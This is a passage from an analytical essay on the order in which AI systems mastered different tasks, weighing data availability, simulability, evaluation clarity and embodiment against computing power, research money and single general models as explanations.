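Employment data are so far a poor way to settle the question. Broady and colleagues found that employment grew by about 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where Copilot was most useful, and fell by about 1% where it was least useful. But that period included the pandemic and was mostly before ChatGPT's release.

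Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that the old indices failed because they extrapolated from what AI could do at the time. Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency, so they rated tasks as easier to automate when success was easy to measure. Erdil thinks measurable success does matter, but because it gives a learning program something to train on. Erdil also reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits question answering, programming and mathematics.

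Specialists made much the same mistake as late as July 2022, when the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked twelve computer scientists to rate 13 tasks from vocational exams. According to the OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, their average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. They thought the hardest parts were fine handwork, talking with patients and presenting new ideas. After ChatGPT came out four months later, the experts conceded that it had closed some of the gaps in language and reasoning, but their doubts about handwork have held up much better.

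### Computing power, money and one general model

The features may only seem to matter because something else, most obviously computing power, determined when AI could do each task. Erdil estimates that around 2023 the largest AI training runs began to use more computation than a person's brain does by the age of 30. Shortly afterwards, AI managed translation, conversation, short fiction and mathematics. Faster chips also explain much of why AI succeeded at photographs in the years after 2012 and at Go in 2016.

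Computing power explains when AI did these tasks much better than it explains the order. Ranking tasks by computing power requires knowing how much each one needs. Moravec tried to estimate this and put theorem proving level with chess, but AI achieved them 29 years apart. People working on laundry and on the Putnam also had access to the same chips, so access to chips doesn't explain the difference in progress between the two.

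Two comparisons hold computing power roughly constant. Gemini and Claude each translated much better into Chinese than into Icelandic, although the same trained model handled both languages. Figure's robot did the same chores far better after training on recordings of people's hands, but this comparison is less controlled because the extra recordings also meant extra training. In both comparisons, more data accompanied better results. No comparable experiment in the nine cases isolates simulability or evaluation clarity.

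Research attention and money are harder to separate from the features, because companies choose tasks that look feasible. For example, IBM built special chips for chess, and OpenAI chose to spend computing time on thousands of open problems. But money did not speed up progress on self-driving cars much, and machines learned to write essays largely as a by-product of predicting text. Attention probably explains some of the gaps between similar tasks, such as poker and Angry Birds, but it does not explain the gap between mathematics and laundry well.

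The third rival, one general model doing many tasks, does the most damage. Counting the four tasks that depend on large language models as a single event, with the ratings that translation and conversation share, leaves six events and 15 pairs:

| Feature | Ratings at the claim | Ratings before arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Data availability | 6 / 2 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 6 |
| Simulability | 7 / 1 / 7 | 7 / 4 / 4 |
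| Evaluation clarity | 9 / 3 / 3 | 7 / 1 / 7 |
| Embodiment | 8 / 3 / 4 | 8 / 3 / 4 |

Every feature except data now seems to predict the order reasonably well. Embodiment has improved the most, and by a large amount, only because the new way of counting no longer has it losing several pairs for the same reason. The milestones also amount to fewer independent tests when counted this way, because seven of the eleven that AI had reached by February 2023 involve language or code. Data's success on the settled pairs comes largely from one observation, that language models arrived before good household robots.

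Even six may be too many separate events, because photographs, Go and driving all depended on neural networks that became practical once researchers had fast graphics processors. Counting those three as one event leaves four: chess, the neural networks of the 2010s, language models, and laundry, which hasn't happened. A random ordering of four events would be completely right one time in 24.
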